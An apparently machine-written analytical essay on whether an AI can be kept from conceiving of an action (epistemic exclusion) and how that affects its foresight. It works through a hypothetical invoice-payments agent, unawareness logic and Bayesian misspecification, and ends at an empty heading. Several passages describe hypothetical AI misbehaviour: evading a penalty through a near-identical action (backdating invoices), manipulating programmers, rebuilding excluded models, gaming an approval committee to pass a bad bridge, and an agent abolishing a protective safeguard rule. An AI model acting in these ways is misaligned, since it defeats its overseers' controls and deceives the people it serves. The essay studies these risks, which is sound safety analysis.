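# Whether a learned system can be unable to conceive of a kind of action, and what that does to its foresight

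## What it means for an agent to be unable to conceive of an action

In economics and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses among actions to bring about some results rather than others, such as a person, a firm, or a chess program. To choose well, it needs a model of what would follow from each choice, and that model is never complete. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. The agent's model has to fit inside the environment it models, so it always leaves something out.

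A person's inability to conceive of an action is mostly an accident of memory and experience, but developers can also create this inability deliberately in an AI system. A developer who does not want a system to commit fraud may try to keep it from learning about fraud at all, for example through data filtering, which removes text on the subject before training. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes the more radical and still hypothetical method of its title, which is to stop an AI from modelling a chosen part of reality. A system with no idea of forgery cannot plan one, but the worry is that it will also fail to foresee a forgery by somebody else.

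Suppose a company has a payments agent, an AI system that checks and pays suppliers' invoices. Its makers removed everything about forgery from its training so that it would never produce a false document. An invoice for £10,000 arrives in a familiar supplier's name, with the right logo and order number but a new bank account. Somebody may have forged it. The agent can pay at once or ring the supplier first, which costs £20 in staff time.

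### What the agent plans with

Here, a concept is an internal representation that a system can use to recognise, predict or plan a kind of thing. Having a concept in this sense does not require consciousness. For example, a spam filter that sorts new mail correctly has a crude concept of spam. An agent's model consists of all its concepts and its expectations about how the things they represent affect one another. Its action set is the set of actions in that model, whether for the agent itself or for others. Its hypothesis class is the set of explanations it can consider for what it observes. Foresight means predicting events, including what other agents do, well enough to prepare for them.

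Planning is then a search through the agent's set of actions. For each action, the agent uses its model to work out what would follow under each hypothesis and weights the results by their probabilities. It then picks the best action. Suppose the payments agent has two explanations for the new account number. Either the supplier changed banks (95%) or a clerk mistyped (5%), which would cost £30 to put right. Paying without a call has an expected cost of £1.50 and the call costs £20, so the agent pays. Now add the hypothesis that a stranger forged the invoice, with a probability of 1%. The expected cost of paying without a call rises by about £100, so calling becomes the better choice. A faster computer would not have changed the agent's first answer, because the arithmetic was correct and the forgery hypothesis was missing.

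The action set differs from the list of everything the machinery can physically do. The payments agent can output any string of characters, including forged invoices. These are forgeries because of a pattern across several ordinary steps, such as copying a letterhead, typing a number and sending a file. Osogami (2025) argues in *Position* that regulators should judge AI agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. Forgery illustrates why the sequence matters, because no single step need look suspicious. Removing the concept of forgery leaves all the steps available, but the agent has no reason to put them together or to suspect that someone else has.

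### Three claims that can each fail

The worry about the payments agent rests on three claims, and it needs all of them.

The exclusion claim is that a system will lack the concept of a kind of action if that kind is kept out of its data, reasoning or options. The claim is false if the agent can still work out what forgery is, for example, from what remains in its training, such as signatures, lies, money and disputes about authorship. In that case, exclusion has neither made the agent incapable of planning a forgery, as the developer hopes, nor left it unable to foresee one, as the critic fears.

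The foresight claim is that a missing concept makes the agent worse at anticipating what others do. This fails wherever something else prompts the same precaution, even though the claim sounds almost true by definition. For example, a company rule that someone must call the supplier whenever bank details change would catch the forged invoice even if the agent took every new account number for a typing error.

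The repair claim is that the agent cannot fill the gap by itself. But an agent might work out the idea of forgery after a few losses, or always reserve some probability for explanations it has not thought of. Somebody might also tell it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) examines whether anybody would have a reason to, using a model of procurement. The buyer draws up contracts without having thought of some of the costs a supplier might have, and the supplier can point this out beforehand. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, suppliers with those costs speak up, because otherwise they get no contract worth signing. If she has overlooked only low costs, no supplier mentions them, because the efficient suppliers profit from her ignorance and the others would get worse terms if she knew. In the forgery case, the forger has much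 the same reason to stay silent as the efficient suppliers, but the real supplier, who is still waiting for his £10,000, has a reason to speak up.

### Five conditions that look alike

Suppose an auditor reads a year of the payments agent's output and finds no forged invoices. At least five different states of the agent would explain this, and they have very different consequences when the agent receives an invoice forged by someone else.

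| Condition | What the payments agent's model contains | What happens to the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the action | Forgery, along with a trained disposition not to commit it | The agent can suspect it and ring the supplier |
| Lacking the facts | The idea of a false document, but not how people make one | The agent checks for the wrong signs, such as a missing stamp |
| Thinking it too unlikely | Forgery, at a probability close to zero | The agent pays, having ruled forgery out |
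| Having no representation | Only correct, mistaken and duplicate invoices | The agent pays, or files it as a clerical error |
| Being unable to acquire one | The same, and neither explanation nor examples change it | The agent pays, and pays the next one too |

Reading more records of the agent's behaviour will not help the auditor much. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* draws on a theorem about causal inference which shows that observation alone cannot establish how an agent would behave after someone intervenes in its environment, though it can sometimes set bounds on that behaviour. The auditor therefore has to question the agent, give it new information, teach it something or examine its internals.

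### What would tell one condition from the next

One can test whether an agent merely refuses an action, or is unable to conceive of it, by asking it to recognise the action instead of performing it. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a test of this kind, with 300 basic requests on ten sensitive topics. A language model first predicts whether it would refuse a request and rates the request's harm. It then receives the same request in a new conversation, with no memory of the prediction. A model that can predict its own refusals and rate the harm sensibly almost certainly has a concept of the action.

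In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three open chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. They found separate "directions" for harmfulness and refusal, meaning patterns of internal activity that an experimenter can strengthen or weaken. They gave the models harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked whether each could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards yes, while strengthening the refusal direction left it at no. Further training that made models accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal representation of harm. In these models, then, refusal can be removed without removing the concept of harm. But the experiment mainly concerns harmfulness in general, and provides little evidence about whether a model has an idea as specific as invoice forgery.

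Refusal also shows in what an agent does instead. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, says that a system penalised for an action it still rates as best will probably turn to the most similar action that escapes the penalty. A payments agent penalised for forging invoices might start backdating genuine ones. An agent with no concept of forgery would not be able to search for actions similar to it.

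The wording of an answer does not reliably show whether a model refused or failed. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi from four smaller models, all given the same label by an automatic judge. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model had avoided the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Among larger models, refusal was the biggest group in every language, so refusal and failure are most often confused in the least competent models.

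Examining a model's internal state also leaves some uncertainty about whether it has a concept. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) fitted a simple statistical readout to a model's internal state to distinguish ten categories of harmful request. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the readout scored 0.937, compared with 0.497 when the experimenters shuffled the labels. But it already scored 0.903 at the model's first layer of processing, so much of what it detects may be vocabulary. A system can contain information without using it to predict anything, and a concept in the sense used here has to be usable.

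An agent that lacks facts improves as soon as it gets them. *Strong uncontainability*, another wiki entry, gives the example of asking someone from the 10th century how people in the 20th might cool a house. The medieval person understands the problem and has decent suggestions, such as leading a stream through the living room, but would not expect an air conditioner to work from its blueprint until somebody explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity drives a compressor. One could test the payments agent in the same way by telling it that anyone can edit the text of a PDF. If it lacked only facts, it will immediately start checking files differently. An agent that thinks forgery too unlikely to matter may already know that PDFs can be edited, and would instead need evidence about how often forgeries occur. The line between lacking a fact and lacking a concept is blurry,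 because it depends on how finely one describes the action. The medieval person, for example, has the concept of cooling a house but not the concept of a compressor.

It is harder to tell an agent that considers forgery too unlikely from one that has no representation of it, because both pay the invoice without hesitating. Schipper's *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) describes unawareness as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information", and Francetich and Schipper turn the difference into a question, which here would be whether the agent has considered that someone might have forged the invoice. The question carries no information about this invoice, so an agent that was certain of the answer has no reason to revise its estimate, but an agent that lacked the idea learns that it had overlooked something and may reassess.

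Schipper's test uses bets. Suppose one contract pays £100 if someone forged the invoice, and another pays £100 if nobody did. An agent that is sure nobody did will pay nothing for the first and close to £100 for the second. If an agent lacks the concept of forgery, changing the sum in either contract does not change what it prefers. Spelling out the condition would make the agent aware of forgery, so the contracts in Schipper's theory are more like the purchase of a firm, where a buyer may sign without noticing every liability in the small print.

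A confident wrong answer does not show that an agent is unable to conceive of an action. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) points out that someone who wrongly believes they know a thing is still aware of it, even though they meet a standard definition of unawareness. The question test assumes that the agent reasons coherently, but language models' answers often shift with the phrasing, so a changed estimate may only reflect suggestibility. Asking also introduces the idea to the agent, so the auditor can ask only once.

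An agent that lacks the concept may still be able to acquire it. One can test this by teaching it the concept with explanations and examples, then checking whether it can tell new forgeries from new honest mistakes. *Strong uncontainability* describes an extreme case for humans, in which a machine might have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had watched it use them, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee looking at one. Successful teaching shows that the agent can acquire the concept, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because the teaching may have been poor.

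### The assumption that a more capable agent conceives of all that we do

Much argument about advanced AI assumes that a very capable system, because it is smarter than its makers, can think of anything they could think of doing through a given channel. Anyone listing the ways things might go wrong may therefore credit it with every trick a human could devise. The entry *Rich domain* says that, as a working rule, safety research has to assume an intelligence above ours that could exploit "the tiniest loophole".

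Assuming that a capable system can conceive of an action is cautious when the aim is to contain the system, because overestimating it leads only to some unnecessary safeguards. The assumption is no longer cautious when people rely on the system to protect them. A company that assumes its payments agent must have thought of forgery, because the agent is so clever, will not bother with a rule about phoning suppliers to check.

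A system that outperforms humans overall does not necessarily have every idea that humans have. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* considers a system that is less competent than a human overall but searches a part of the space of possible actions that humans handle badly. Conversely, a system could beat us overall and never search some part of that space that we know well. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could in principle have arranged its stones to spell a threat. More computing power would not have led it to try, because its model of the game included positions and moves but not an opponent who could be frightened.

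The 20th century could do nearly everything the 10th could, along with new things such as air conditioning, but it had inherited the 10th century's knowledge. Exclusion is an attempt to stop a system from inheriting an idea in this way. The assumption can still hold only if the system can rebuild the missing idea from related ones and its task gives it occasion to do so. AlphaGo had neither the related ideas nor the occasion. A language model trained on a large share of human writing still has plenty of material about people deceiving one another for money, even after its makers have removed every page on forgery. The payments agent has occasion to use such material each time an invoice arrives with a new account number.

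## How a missing possibility distorts knowledge, prediction and planning

Suppose exclusion has worked, and the payments agent has no representation of forgery at all. Even describing what such an agent knows is hard, because the standard mathematics of knowledge in economics cannot represent an agent that lacks a concept in this way.

### The theorem that standard models preclude unawareness

The standard model starts with a set of states, written Ω, each a complete description of how things might be. An event is a set of states. For example, "Someone forged this invoice" is the set of states in which someone did. For any event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened, and ¬E is the set of states outside E. So ¬K(E) is the set of states in which the agent does not know that E has happened, and K¬K(E) is the set in which it knows that it does not know this.

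Most economic models assume that agents always know what they don't know, as someone waiting for a coin to land does. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example that doesn't fit this assumption, in which a man signs a contract to have a house built without foreseeing that city regulations forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know about the rule, and he does not know that he does not know about it. A natural first definition of unawareness is this double ignorance.

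A variation on a Sherlock Holmes story shows what is wrong with the double-ignorance test for unawareness. If a burglar breaks in, the dog barks. If a stray dog gets in, the cat howls. A quiet night therefore means that nobody came. Watson draws the right conclusion from either noise but none from silence, so on a quiet night he still considers all three cases possible. He doesn't know that a burglar broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he hasn't ruled out the case with the burglar, in which he would know. By this test, he is unaware of a burglar. But by the same test he is aware of the event "Watson is unaware of a burglar", which is absurd, because nobody can think of that event without thinking of burglars.

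Dekel and colleagues therefore state conditions that unawareness should meet, without defining it. They write U(E) for the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. In the table, ⊆ means "lies within", ∩ gives the states that two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set.

| Condition | In symbols | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | If it is unaware of forgery, it does not know that someone forged the invoice, and does not know that it does not know |
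| KU introspection | KU(E) = ∅ | It never knows that forgery is a thing it is unaware of |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) | If it is unaware of forgery, it is also unaware of being unaware of forgery |
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | It always knows what is true in every state, such as "either someone forged this invoice or nobody did" |

KU introspection still lets the agent know that it is missing something. It only rules out knowing what. Each condition looks reasonable, but together they imply that the agent is never unaware of anything:

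U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

If the agent is unaware of forgery in some state, then by AU introspection it is also unaware of that unawareness. Plausibility applies to every event, including the event that the agent is unaware of forgery, so the agent does not know that it does not know about its unawareness. By KU introspection, the agent does not know about its unawareness in any state, so the event "the agent does not know about its unawareness" is Ω, the set of all states. The agent therefore does not know Ω in the state we started from. But necessitation requires it to know Ω in every state, so that state cannot exist.

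If we replace necessitation with the assumption that an agent who knows something also knows whatever follows from it, unawareness becomes possible. But an agent who is unaware of even one thing then knows nothing.

Necessitation is the obvious assumption to question, since it implies that the agent knows a statement about forgery. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an unaware agent violates necessitation, so nobody can use it to refute the standard model, and proposes a revised version that allows unawareness. Dekel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their second theorem assumes only that an agent who is aware of something knows the trivial truths about it. For example, an agent that has thought of duplicate invoices knows that this invoice either is or isn't a duplicate. But in a standard model every trivial truth holds in all states,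 so they are all the same event, Ω. An agent that knows the trivial truth about duplicates therefore also knows the one about forgery, which means that an agent unaware of one thing must be unaware of everything.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, a 2016 extended abstract, disputes the result more broadly. It separates three notions of awareness and argues that a single set of states may be inadequate for only one of them. It seems safest to read the theorem as a list of assumptions that cannot all hold at once. It does not show that standard models fail for every kind of gap in awareness.

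### Two ways round the theorem

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. The first, which they call "real states", is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second, "event sufficiency", is that if two statements are true in exactly the same states, the agent knows both or neither. The best-known models of unawareness each drop one of these assumptions.

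Computer scientists had dropped event sufficiency more than a decade before the theorem. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the version Schipper (2014) sets out in *Awareness*, each state has a list of the statements the agent can think about. The agent implicitly knows a statement if it is true in every state the agent considers possible, and explicitly knows it if the statement is also on the list. The payments agent implicitly knows both truisms but explicitly knows only the one about duplicates, even though both are true in the same states.

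Implicit knowledge is the awkward part. In another survey, *Unawareness* (2014), Schipper compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. An outsider can use such a model to describe an agent, but the agent could not use it to think about its own situation, because it would learn about forgery by reading the model.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, give up real states instead. They replace the single state space with several linked ones, each with its own vocabulary. For the payments agent, a richer space would describe whether each invoice is a duplicate and whether it is forged, while a poorer one would describe only whether it is a duplicate. Deleting everything about forgery from a state in the richer space gives its counterpart in the poorer one. The actual state is in the richer space, but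 the agent considers only states in the poorer one, where "the invoice is forged" is neither true nor false.

In this model the proof no longer rules out unawareness. The agent still never knows that it is unaware of forgery, but "the agent does not know this" now covers only the states whose vocabulary includes forgery, instead of every state. Knowing that one is in such a state is the same as being aware of forgery, which the agent is not. The chain therefore ends where it began, with the states in which the agent is unaware of forgery, instead of in the empty set. Necessitation also holds, because the agent can know the whole collection of spaces without knowing which vocabulary the true state needs.

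The drawback of this model is that someone has to draw up the spaces, one for each selection of facts, so three yes-or-no facts already require eight. That person also has to know which fact the agent lacks, so the model can describe a gap from outside but can't help an agent find its own.

The model's main advantage is that it covers several agents at once, which matters for foresight. Heifetz and colleagues illustrate it with the sale of a firm, and Schipper retells the example with a price of $100 a share. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would lower the value by $20, but not of an innovation that would raise it by $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. The owner therefore thinks the shares are worth $100 or $80 and finds an offer of $100 generous, while the buyer thinks they are worth $100 or $120 and finds the same price cheap. Each knows what the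 other has overlooked and so supposes that the other values the shares at exactly $100, which means that neither learns anything from the other's willingness to trade at that price. Well-known theorems say that rational agents should not make such purely speculative trades, but Heifetz and colleagues show that unawareness makes them possible.

In this example, neither side can attribute to the other a thought that it could not have itself. The owner can imagine a buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit, but not one who hopes for an innovation. Similarly, the payments agent can represent a supplier who has mistyped a number or forgotten an earlier invoice, but not one who intends to deceive it with a forgery. Its model of suppliers therefore has the same gap as its model of invoices.

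Economists' models also usually assume that an agent is aware of a compound statement exactly when it is aware of every elementary statement in it. Schipper calls this "not completely innocent", because people who have every part of an idea sometimes fail to connect them. Forgery looks like such a case. If the modeller builds it out of letterheads, bank accounts and lies, an agent that can think about each of those counts as aware of forgery, even if it has never put them together. To represent an agent that has the parts but not the idea, the modeller has to treat forgery as elementary. The models can therefore show what would follow if a real system had this gap, but not whether it would have the gap after its makers removed the word and the examples.

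### Learning from evidence when an explanation is missing

The payments agent will see more invoices, but under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, they will not correct it. The rule multiplies the old probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. If the old probability is zero, the new one is zero too, whatever the evidence.

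Statisticians have a rule against this, called Cromwell's rule, that one should assign a probability of zero or one only to logical falsehoods and logical truths (Dennis Lindley, quoted in Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016, *New Theory about Old Evidence*). But nobody can apply the rule to a hypothesis they have not thought of. Forgery does not appear in the payments agent's calculations at all. Strictly speaking, this differs from assigning it a probability of zero, but Wenmackers and Romeijn argue that the effect is the same.

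For example, the company's software flags any batch of invoices that looks odd, and the payments agent has to work out the cause. The agent knows of two causes, mistakes by clerks and duplicates from suppliers. If clerks have been making mistakes, 10% of the invoices in a flagged batch show a changed bank account. If suppliers have been sending duplicates, 30% do, since a supplier who moves banks often sends its unpaid invoices again. If a forger is behind the batch, 60% do, since he wants the money in his own account but may first send some invoices with the real details to see whether anyone checks. The agent has no hypothesis for forgery. It starts with even odds between mistakes and duplicates, and then receives a batch of 20 in which 12 invoices show a changed account.

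Each changed account is three times as probable under duplicates as under mistakes, and each unchanged one is 7/9 as probable. The odds in favour of duplicates are therefore

(0.3 ÷ 0.1)¹² × (0.7 ÷ 0.9)⁸ ≈ 531,000 × 0.134 ≈ 71,000 to 1.

The agent is now almost certain of a false explanation. Duplicates explain the batch far better than clerical mistakes do, but forgery makes the same batch about 47 times as probable as duplicates do. If the agent had given forgery a starting probability of just 1% and split the rest evenly, it would now put forgery at about 48%.

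More invoices would make things worse. In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk studied misspecification, where the truth lies outside the hypothesis class. He showed that, under fairly mild conditions and with independent observations, a Bayesian learner's probability eventually concentrates on whichever hypothesis is nearest the truth. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one divides each observation's probability under the truth by its probability under the hypothesis, takes the logarithm, and averages over the observations that the truth produces. With a true rate of 60%, the distance is about 0.19 for duplicates and 0.75 for mistakes. The difference of 0.56 means that each new invoice multiplies the odds of duplicates over mistakes by about 1.75 on average, for as long as the forgeries continue.

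Berk's distance measures only how well a hypothesis predicts the data, not what the hypothesis would lead the agent to do. The duplicates hypothesis comes closer than the mistakes hypothesis to predicting how often bank details change, but it gives the agent no more reason to ring anyone.

The agent could have noticed that something was wrong by checking whether even its best hypothesis made the data likely. Bayes' rule doesn't check this, because it only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another. If duplicates were the cause, a batch of 20 should contain about 6 changed accounts, and the chance of 12 or more would be about 0.5%. So the agent can be almost certain that duplicates are a better explanation than mistakes and still have good reason to doubt that duplicates are the cause.

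In an example from Wenmackers and Romeijn, a food inspector comes to consider an explanation she had left out. She tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella, assuming that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five test positive. This result is 3.2 million times more likely if the kitchen is careless, but even a careless kitchen would produce it only about once in 3,000 visits. So she stops testing dishes and begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated.

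The inspector could consider contamination as another explanation. An agent without the idea of forgery can conclude from a poor fit only that something is wrong, and one bad result may be chance. In 200 ordinary batches of duplicates, the agent should expect about one result as extreme as this. The check also covers only what the agent counts. If a forger changes the account on 30% of his invoices and leaves the old details on the rest, the count will match the duplicates hypothesis perfectly.

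A missing hypothesis can also keep people from collecting the evidence that would reveal it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon recalls in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* that Volta's battery gave scientists a steady electric current in 1800, but nobody found that a current could deflect a compass needle until Oersted did in 1820. Static charges had no such effect, and a current deflects the needle only when the needle is in the right position, so scientists had little reason to try that arrangement.

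### Choosing a precaution

False beliefs matter here because they affect what the agent does next. Suppose it can either run a quick check on a flagged invoice or telephone the supplier. The table gives the loss from each choice in arbitrary units, on the assumption that a call always settles the matter. The figures are new and were chosen to keep the sums simple.

| | Honest error | Duplicate | Forgery |
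|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Telephone call | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A cautious planner might choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Without the forgery column, the quick check's worst loss is 4 and the call's is 6, so the agent runs the quick check. With the column, the quick check's worst loss rises to 100 while the call's stays at 6, so the agent calls. Telling the planner without the column to be more careful would change nothing, because it is already preparing for the worst case it can represent. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014), a study of planning with undiscovered actions, likewise treats an agent that does not suspect any gap as ignoring what it is unaware of.

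A planner that minimizes average cost needs to know how common forgeries are. If errors and duplicates are equally frequent, a quick check costs 2.5 on average when there is no forgery. If a share p of flagged invoices are forgeries, the average is 2.5 × (1 − p) + 100 × p, which exceeds the alternative's cost of 6 once p passes about 3.6%. Below that, the quick check is the better policy. At 1%, for example, it costs about 3.5 per invoice. An agent with no concept of forgery would estimate 2.5, which is too low, but would still correctly choose the quick check. The missing concept does not harm its decisions in this case, because adding it would not change which action is best.

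The source of the forgeries therefore matters. Accidents, such as misprints that happen to look like fraud, occur at a rate that does not depend on the company's precautions. A forger, however, looks for forgeries that get through. Without knowing anything about how the agent works, he can send several kinds of false document and then repeat whichever one gets paid. If this raises the share of forgeries to 20%, the quick check costs an average of 22 per invoice, compared with 6 for calling.

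The agent's learning does not protect it. As the forged invoices arrive, it becomes more certain that they are duplicates. But even if it thought every invoice was a duplicate, it would not spend 6 on a call, because a duplicate costs only 4 after a quick check. A loss of 100 would be an obvious failure of absolute fit, but the agent may not learn of the loss until the real supplier asks for payment, and by then it may have paid several more forged invoices.

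A company rule that someone must telephone about every invoice would still catch the forgeries. But once forgers learn that the company always calls, they go elsewhere, the share of forgeries falls well below 3.6%, and the calls look wasteful. An agent with the concept of forgery can work out that the calls are keeping forgeries rare, while an agent without the concept sees only that it spends 6 on every invoice to avoid losses of 1 or 4. If the second agent has the authority to make the process more efficient, it will abolish the rule, so the rule protects the company only if that agent can't revise it.

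### Making room for "something else"

A natural remedy is to add "something I have not thought of" to the list of explanations. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. Doctors use one when they allow that a patient's symptoms may come from some unknown disease. When someone discovers a new disease, it becomes a separate hypothesis and the catch-all shrinks to the diseases still unknown, as a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

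A set of explanations needs a catch-all hypothesis, covering whatever the others leave out, because the probabilities add up to one only if the set is complete. In a 1962 discussion reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard denied that anybody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Salmon reports that the philosopher Abner Shimony thought the catch-all deserves a fairly high probability, because science is hard and has often surprised people. In many past disputes between theories, nobody had yet thought of the one that eventually won.

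To update on evidence using Bayes' rule, the agent needs to know how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis, which is called the hypothesis's likelihood. It can calculate how probable 12 changed accounts are if the cause is duplicates, but it cannot do this for a cause it has not thought of.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 10% to the catch-all, "something else", and 45% each to mistakes and duplicates. If the unknown cause changes the account 60% of the time, the batch raises the catch-all's probability to about 91%. If it hardly ever changes the account, that probability falls to almost zero. The agent could treat every rate of change as equally likely, which gives about 73%, but that makes an assumption about a hypothesis whose contents nobody knows. Wenmackers and Romeijn define the catch-all as the set of all ways of assigning probabilities to the evidence except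 those that known theories produce, so it has no single likelihood.

Salmon also regards the likelihood on the catch-all as a problem and looks for a way to choose between theories without it. One way is to compare only the specific theories on the list. The catch-all causes trouble in the overall probability of the evidence, which cancels when one takes the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities. In the payments case, that ratio is the 71,000 to 1 in favour of duplicates. Leaving out the catch-all makes the comparison exact, but it also excludes forgery, which could only fall under the catch-all.

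Philosophers call a related difficulty the problem of new theories. Once somebody proposes forgery, it needs a probability, which would naturally come out of the catch-all's share. John Earman, as Wenmackers and Romeijn report, described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all. He also objected that later theories would then get smaller and smaller shares, although there is no reason to think them less likely to be true. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by giving the catch-all a range of probabilities, or none. However, *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their scheme loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian who considers the true hypothesis will end up agreeing with it, and offers a repair.

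The catch-all is still useful for planning, because a decision may need less information than a calculation of probabilities does. The agent does not know what "something else" is, but it knows that it cannot lose more on an invoice than the amount it pays. If that amount is 100, the earlier calculation applies unchanged. The agent should telephone if it assigns a probability of more than about 3.6% to "something else" and assumes that the whole payment might be at risk. It can reach this conclusion without knowing any likelihood or having the concept of forgery.

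Schipper's survey extends a distinction by the economist Frank Knight. An agent facing risk knows the possibilities and their probabilities, an agent facing ambiguity knows the possibilities but struggles to assign them probabilities, and an unaware agent does not know all the possibilities. With a catch-all, the payments agent behaves like someone facing ambiguity and can use the methods people use to cope with it. For example, if it can only place the catch-all's probability between 1% and 10%, it can act on the higher figure.

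This works only if the agent already assigns some probability to the catch-all and puts an upper limit on the loss. An agent that thought "something else" could lead to a loss of any size would have to telephone about every invoice, and might then worry that the calls were unsafe too. That worry would have some basis, because the table gives a call the same loss of 6 in every column, but in the "something else" column this figure is a guess. If the agent has never thought of forgery, it has no reason to distrust the telephone number printed on the invoice, and the person who answers may be the forger.

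## Proposals to keep an AI from modelling a subject

So far, this report has assumed that the payments agent lacks the idea of forgery. Creating such a gap in a capable AI is an engineering problem. When Yudkowsky described epistemic exclusion in 2015, he wrote that nobody had investigated how to achieve it in a "reflectively stable" way, meaning that an AI able to rewrite its own program would choose to keep the restriction. An AI that values accurate predictions would otherwise have a reason to remove it, because being unable to model a subject makes its predictions worse.

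An exclusion can be total, so that the AI does not model the subject at all, or partial, so that it uses only approved models that are less accurate than the best it could build. Under a partial exclusion, the payments agent's model might include the fact that 2% of new account numbers come from forgers, but nothing about how forgers choose when to act.

### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky's main example excludes a subject only in part. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that may learn all it can about materials and machines but may model minds only in ways on an approved list. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. "Behaviorist" refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

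Arbital lists four dangers that keeping an AI from modelling minds might reduce. The most familiar is that an AI with a detailed understanding of its programmers could deceive or manipulate them. Another is "mindcrime", Bostrom's term for the moral catastrophe of an AI containing huge numbers of conscious beings, which might happen if its models of people were conscious. An AI that understands minds may also find it easier to improve its own. Finally, the AI might model a distant, hostile superintelligence in enough detail to be swayed by what it would threaten or offer.

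The entry outlines two designs. One is a cleanly built AI, possibly able to modify itself, that detects when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds and sends it to the approved models. This requires the AI to notice every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans only partly affect, such as traffic, prices and most of what happens in a city.

The other design is an AI that runs on known algorithms, does not improve itself, and has capabilities that its makers chose one by one. Human monitors could review each new subject before the AI models it, and never approve the manipulation of programmers. But if the AI asked for a new model of some human activity every second, the monitors would have to check 86,400 requests a day.

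Excluding distant civilisations would be easier, because nobody has seen any aliens and the rest of the AI's model does not depend on them. An exclusion therefore damages the AI's predictions more when its subject is closely connected to everything else the AI has to predict.

### How a forbidden model comes back

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem of connected facts by asking how to build an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except what is in your basement. He suspects that many simple attempts would produce something that is not technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose.

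Suppose the basement contains a freezer. The developers delete everything labelled "basement" and train the AI to predict what happens in the rest of the house, including when the owner will next go shopping. At first the AI relies on the average time between trips, and it is often wrong because the owner shops when the freezer is nearly empty. But it can observe what she carries through the basement door. Suppose that, during training, it develops an internal counter that rises by one for each frozen meal she takes down and falls by one for each meal she brings up. A low count predicts a shopping trip, so the counter reduces the AI's errors and training reinforces it. If she took 12 meals down on Monday and has since brought 5 up, the counter stands at 7, which is the number of meals in the freezer if it was empty on Monday morning.

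If the developers find the counter and delete it, the errors return, and training again pushes the AI to reduce them. The AI may then keep the same information as two totals, one for meals carried down and one for meals carried up, neither of which looks like a record of what is in the basement. To prevent this, the developers would have to hide the basement door from the AI as well, or accept poor predictions about shopping.

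The pressure to model a subject is only as strong as the resulting gain in predictive accuracy. A box of letters that nobody has opened for years affects nothing upstairs, so the AI has no reason to model it and no evidence to work from. If forged invoices arrive every week and the real suppliers complain a month later, a payments agent that has to predict complaints may develop a substitute for the concept of forgery. It then regains some foresight, and its makers lose some of their protection. But a new kind of forgery has not yet led to any complaints, so, as with the letters, the agent has no evidence to learn from when it first needs to recognise that kind.

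Yudkowsky's other example is a very good mathematician who never learns, or cares, whether 333 is prime. Hiding evidence would not work here, because the mathematician can find the answer by arithmetic. Adding a number's digits shows whether 9 divides it, a method related to "casting out nines". The digits of 333 add up to 9, so 9 divides it and it is not prime. The mathematician would have to avoid this method whenever it saw 333. It would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), which gives 300 + 30 + 3. If its makers blocked that multiplication too, it could still work out that 3 × 110 is 330 and add another 3, and they could not close every such route without damaging its ordinary arithmetic.

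A behaviorist genie could rebuild a model of minds the way the AI rebuilt the freezer. Suppose it designs bridges and its makers reward it whenever a committee approves one. It may learn that committees prefer designs with many safety charts and a low initial cost estimate. A list of the features that win approval is a crude model of the committee, even if it includes nothing about what anyone thinks, and the genie could use it to get a bad bridge approved.

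### Filtering computations instead of subjects

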